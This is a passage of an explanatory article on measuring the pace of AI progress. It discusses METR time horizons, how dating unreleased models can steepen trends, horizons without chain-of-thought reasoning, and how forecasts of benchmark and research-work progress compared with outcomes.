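The case for a lasting change of pace depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. An earlier estimate that included fewer of the new models was 1.7.

Mixing public and unreleased models can by itself make a trend look steeper. Suppose a company's scores rise by 16 points a year and it releases each model three months after finishing it. If a chart uses release dates for the older models and completion dates for the newest, the last year will seem to bring 20 points, or 1.25 times the true pace. A ratio of 1.9 would require a delay of about 11 months, so dating probably explains at most part of the effect.

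According to Infobae, METR says that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

### Different kinds of work

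Most of these figures are for tasks whose answers software can check. In a separate study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Margondai and colleagues report that the study covered nine benchmark domains.

A time horizon is not a suitable measure for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how well models do on them, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of workplace tasks. If a task that takes people an hour is no harder for a model than one that takes them five minutes, the time horizon and its doubling time have little meaning.

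The pace can also differ within a single field, depending on how a model is allowed to work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019. GPT-6 Astra then broke the trend with a horizon that is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, or 2.3 to 3.7 doublings above GPT-5.5's. The estimate is rough because the model has almost saturated the test, but the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a similar horizon of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

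The pace of progress is harder to measure for work that requires judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models performed in late 2026, but measuring a rate of progress requires results from the same test on at least two dates. The AI Index's figure on household robots has the same limitation.

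Epoch AI has separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it adjusts them all to the level of its general index, the ECI. The scales can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall capability, but not whether AI as a whole is further ahead in mathematics than in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity scale also uses many tests that are not in the general index.

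### Forecasts and outcomes

Measured trends can also be checked with forecasts, since a trend that describes the pace well should predict later results. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the ECI's raw scale up to September 2024 and compared the forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low, and lower still when they included data from before 2023. They had chosen the cut-off as a hard test because it fell just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that set a new record after it was a reasoning model.

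The forecast for models that don't write out their reasoning missed by more. Using data up to April 2026, it projected that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached about 30 minutes in 2026. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a research speed-up at AI companies of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about 2 times at Anthropic.

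Other forecasts have been too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. The length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast had implied. The comparison is useful because it concerns actual work. But it covers only four months, and staff may hand over harder and messier tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

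The two kinds of outcome are compatible, because the forecasts that came out too low were mostly about benchmark scores or time horizons on well-defined tasks, while those Naam criticises were about ordinary research work. METR itself found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

Ho and colleagues' longest forecast, which is still open, is for a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, if the trend of 0.55 units a year continues. Their formula gives about 2,800 hours for a capability of 4.5, which equals 17 weeks only if all 168 hours of each week are counted. At 40 working hours a week, it is about 70 weeks. For a capability of 4.4, which they also mention, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks. Both figures come from extending the formula to tasks more than 60 times as long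 as the longest that Nguyen and Fithian analysed.
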